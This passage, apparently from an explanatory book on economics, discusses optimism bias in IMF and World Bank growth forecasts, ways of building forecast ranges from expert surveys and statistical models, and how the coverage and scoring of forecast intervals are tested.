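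Three years is a short horizon, and optimism seems to grow with distance. Ho and Mauro (2014), in *Growth: Now and Forever?*, studied the forecasts that IMF and World Bank staff make to judge whether a poor country will be able to repay its debts. They had 308 sets of forecasts for 70 countries, made between 2006 and 2013 and running up to 20 years ahead. Most of the outcomes were not yet known, so they compared the forecasts with what past experience would suggest. In data going back to 1950, growth in income per head had followed roughly this rule:

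growth in the next decade = 1.26 + 0.31 × growth in the last decade

The line that best fitted the staff's ten-year forecasts was

forecast for the next decade = 2.2 + 0.37 × growth in the last decade

These are the results for three hypothetical countries, in per cent a year:

| Growth in the last decade | Staff forecast | Rule from past data | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
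| 2.4 (the average) | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 6.0 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 1.3 |

The staff expected fast-growing countries to slow down, but not by enough. They also expected countries that had been shrinking to do better than such countries usually do. Subtracting one equation from the other gives a difference of 0.94 + 0.06 × past growth, so nearly all the optimism applied equally to every country, regardless of past growth. Ho and Mauro caution against dividing the bias this precisely, because many separate teams made the forecasts.

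An error of this size matters to a lender. In one of their examples, a country expects its government debt to stay at 50 per cent of output for 20 years. If growth is half a percentage point a year lower than expected and the government does not change its policies, the debt ends up above 90 per cent.

Ho and Mauro also compared the IMF's published forecasts for 188 countries with actual growth. Forecasts for the current year were almost unbiased. Those for the following year were 0.2 percentage points too high on average, and those for three to five years ahead were about 0.34 points too high. This bias is much smaller than the 1.1 points in the table, though over a shorter horizon. Ho and Mauro left out forecasts made from 2008 onwards to study normal times. But they kept forecasts made in 2005 for 2009, so the financial crisis may account for some of the larger bias at longer horizons.

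*An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Growth Forecasts* (Celasun, Lee and colleagues, 2021) later found a similar pattern in IMF forecasts from 2004 to 2017, which showed little bias in the short term but were too high at two to five years. At those horizons, average past growth would have been a more accurate forecast in up to half of the countries. Evaluations of the World Bank's forecasts remained rare. Tsuchiya (2023) presented *Assessing the World Bank's growth forecasts*, a study of 130 developing and emerging economies, as the first comprehensive one.

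### Why forecasters expect too much

One explanation is that forecasters extend recent growth too far into the future, as Pritchett and Summers argued about China and India. If a country has grown by 6 per cent a year, and its schools and government haven't changed, a forecaster who predicts 3 per cent can't cite an event that would cause the slowdown. But extrapolation cannot explain why the forecasts were also too high for countries that had grown slowly. After a decade in which Latin America's income per head had fallen by 0.5 per cent a year, the World Bank's staff projected growth of 2.2 per cent a year for the 1990s, but actual growth was about 1.5 per cent.

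Forecasters also tend to describe a future in which nothing goes badly wrong. Suppose a country has an 80 per cent chance of growing by 3 per cent a year and a 20 per cent chance of a civil war that would make it shrink by 2 per cent a year. Its expected growth is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 2, or 2 per cent. A forecaster who reports the most likely outcome, 3 per cent, will usually be right but will be too optimistic by one percentage point on average.

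Good evidence supports this account at short horizons. *Reality Check*, a World Bank report, cites a 2021 study by An and others in which forecasts from all the main institutions and the private sector were unbiased once recessions were left out. Forecasters rarely see recessions coming. Loungani and Juhn found in 2002 that, in a large sample of countries, forecasters had still not detected two thirds of recessions by April of the year they happened.

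Incentives may also make forecasts more optimistic. A lender that predicts slow growth may have to refuse a loan or demand spending cuts, and the borrowing government would rather avoid both. Ho and Mauro found that forecasts were more optimistic for countries about to enter an IMF lending programme. However, the IMF and World Bank's ten-year forecasts were about as optimistic as those of the OECD and private economists, many of whom had no loan to justify. Private forecasters may partly follow the official ones, since An and others found that forecasts for the same country and year tend to be very similar.

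Broken policy promises could also explain the extra optimism before lending programmes. A programme's growth forecast normally assumes that the government will carry out the policies it has promised, and some governments do not. This makes the forecast a conditional projection, like those of the 1960s. If broken promises cause the bias, the lender could keep making the forecast but should lower it by the usual shortfall, whereas if incentives are the cause, someone other than the lender should make it. Researchers could separate the two explanations by checking whether the bias disappears in countries that kept their promises.

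Forecasters may also read too much into their detailed knowledge of each country's reforms and projects, and so expect countries to differ more than they do. When the IMF staff's longer-range forecasts had one country growing one percentage point faster than another, the actual gap was less than one point on average.

### Ranges from experts

Correcting the bias would still leave a single number. One way to get a range is to ask experts. Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus did this in a 2018 study, because estimates of the damage from climate change depend on how much the world economy will produce and emit by 2100. They asked 13 economists, chosen for their knowledge of growth, to forecast average growth in income per head up to 2050 and up to 2100. The forecasts covered the world, three income groups, the United States and China. For each, the experts gave a middle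 estimate and the rates they thought growth had a 10, 25, 75 and 90 per cent chance of falling below.

The team then fitted a bell curve to each expert's answers and combined the curves. The final range therefore reflects the disagreement between experts, which averaging their percentiles would leave out. Suppose one expert expects growth of 1.5 per cent and another 2.5 per cent, and each curve has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Averaging the percentiles gives a standard deviation of 1 point, while combining the curves gives √(1² + 0.5²), or 1.12 points.

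The combined median forecast for world growth per person between 2010 and 2100 was 2.1 per cent a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, giving about a two-thirds chance of growth between 1.0 and 3.2 per cent. The average person in 2100 would be 2.4 times as rich as in 2010 at the lower rate and 17 times as rich at the higher rate. The team noted that this was much more uncertainty than existing forecasts implied.

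Thirteen experts who have read the same research may share the same mistakes, and none has a record of successful 90-year forecasts. Researchers can test experts on questions whose answers are already known and give more weight to those whose ranges prove reliable. But an expert who gives good ranges for last decade's growth may not give good ones for 2100.

### Ranges from a statistical model

The alternative is to derive the range from past variation in growth. Müller, Stock and Watson published the final version of their model in 2022. It splits each country's income per head into two parts:

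logarithm of income = common path + the country's gap from that path

The common path follows the rich countries, and its growth rate can drift. Each country's gap from that path moves slowly towards a long-run level, while new shocks keep changing it. The model also groups countries whose incomes have moved similarly, so a shock that raises income in one country raises the forecast for others in its group. For countries with short or erratic records, the estimates also use data from other countries. The team found that this gave narrower ranges than treating each country separately, although the ranges were still very wide.

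A simplified calculation for India, which does not reproduce the team's own forecast, shows how the parts add up. The United States is close to the common path, and the team's 50-year interval for its growth is about 1.65 per cent a year, give or take 1.05 points. India's income per head is roughly an eighth of America's after adjusting for prices. Over 50 years, catching up adds 1.5 points a year to India's growth if the gap halves every 78 years, the fast end of the team's estimates, but only 0.3 points if it takes 502 years to halve.

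Suppose catching up adds 0.9 points, give or take 0.6, and luck specific to India adds or subtracts another 0.8 points. If these sources of error are independent, they combine to √(1.05² + 0.6² + 0.8²), or 1.45 points. The interval for India is then 1.1 to 4.0 per cent a year, which would make Indians between 1.7 and 7 times as rich after 50 years. India's income per head has recently grown by more than 4 per cent a year, but few countries keep up that pace for half a century.

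Good and bad luck in different countries would partly cancel out in a forecast for the world, but errors about the common path would not. The interval for the world would therefore be about as wide as the one for the United States, and more data on individual countries would do little to narrow it.

Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, later combined the two approaches. It asked ten economists about growth in the rich countries as far ahead as 2300, then adjusted simulations from the statistical model to fit their answers. The US Environmental Protection Agency used the resulting projections in 2023 to estimate the damage from greenhouse gases.

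### Testing a range

A 50-year range published today can't be checked against the outcome for 50 years, so researchers usually test their methods by making forecasts from past starting dates, as Lunsford and West did. The share of ranges that contain the outcome, which statisticians call the coverage rate, should be close to the stated probability.

For example, a forecaster in 1961 with no opinion about any of the 12 Asian economies in Rosenstein-Rodan's projections might have expected growth per head of 2 per cent a year in each, with a typical error of 1.8 points. The 67 per cent interval would have been 0.2 to 3.8 per cent. Actual growth from 1961 to 1976 was inside this interval in Ceylon, Indonesia, the Philippines, Pakistan, Burma and India, and above it in the other six, so the coverage rate was 50 per cent.

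Six out of 12 looks too low, but it is weak evidence that the interval was wrong. If the interval had been right and the 12 results independent, there would still have been an 18 per cent chance of six or fewer falling inside it. The direction of the misses is more informative. All six were on the same side, which suggests that the economies shared a boom the forecaster had not allowed for. If so, the 12 results were not independent.

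Coverage alone would reward a forecaster for giving absurdly wide ranges. Statisticians therefore also score intervals, adding a penalty for each miss to the width of the interval. For a 67 per cent interval, the penalty is six times the distance by which the outcome missed. A lower score is better:

| Interval for all 12 economies (% a year) | Share of outcomes inside | Average score |
|---|---|---|
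| 1.0 to 3.0 | 42% | 11.6 |
| 0.2 to 3.8 | 50% | 10.7 |
| −1.0 to 5.0 | 67% | 10.3 |
| −10.0 to 15.0 | 100% | 25.0 |

The third interval does best, but nobody in 1961 could have known to choose it.

The main problem at long horizons is a lack of data, since most countries have income figures only from about 1950. Suppose a researcher fits a model to the first 25 years of growth, then tests 25-year forecasts from every possible starting year. Data to 2023 allow 24 tests, but each shares 24 of its 25 years with the next, and the whole test period is too short for two forecasts that don't overlap. Even with two independent tests, a correct 67 per cent interval would miss both outcomes 11 per cent of the time and exactly one 44 per cent of the time, so almost any result is consistent with a good model.

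Adding countries helps less than it seems to, because they share oil shocks and world recessions. If the results for *n* countries have an average correlation of *ρ*, they are worth about

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent results. With 100 countries and a correlation of only 0.1, that is about nine. Lunsford and West's 50-year results for their simplest model are convincing mainly because its intervals missed so often. A model with a true coverage rate of 55 per cent would be hard to tell from a good one.

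These tests also make the models look slightly better than they are, because the researcher uses revised data that forecasters did not have at the time and usually designs the model after seeing how the century went.

### Wars, new regimes and new technologies

The Müller, Stock and Watson model uses data starting in 1900, so its intervals allow for wars and depressions like those of the twentieth century, but not for a nuclear war between large powers, which has never happened. A model that estimates each country's risks from its own past can also understate them after a long period of stability. Taiwan's steady growth since the 1950s would suggest a fairly narrow range, but a war with China would push growth below it.

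A change of regime creates a different problem, because the possible outcomes may fall into two clusters. In 1961 a well-informed observer might have thought South Korea's new military government equally likely to produce growth of 1 per cent a year, as Burma's did, or 7 per cent. An interval of 3 to 5 per cent, centred on the average of the two, would have missed both outcomes. A lender would have learned more from the two possibilities and their probabilities than from any single interval.

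Some forecasters now do this for new technologies, as Karger and colleagues did for artificial intelligence in their survey of 2025 and 2026. A forecaster can also combine these possibilities into one range. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that technology develops much as before, with expected growth of 2 per cent and a standard deviation of 1 point, and a 20 per cent chance of a far more powerful technology, with expected growth of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 3 points. Overall expected growth is then 2.6 per cent, and the combined standard deviation is 2 points, twice that of the ordinary case.

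In this example, most of the added uncertainty is about how the powerful technology would affect growth if it arrived, and past growth rates are little help in estimating that effect.
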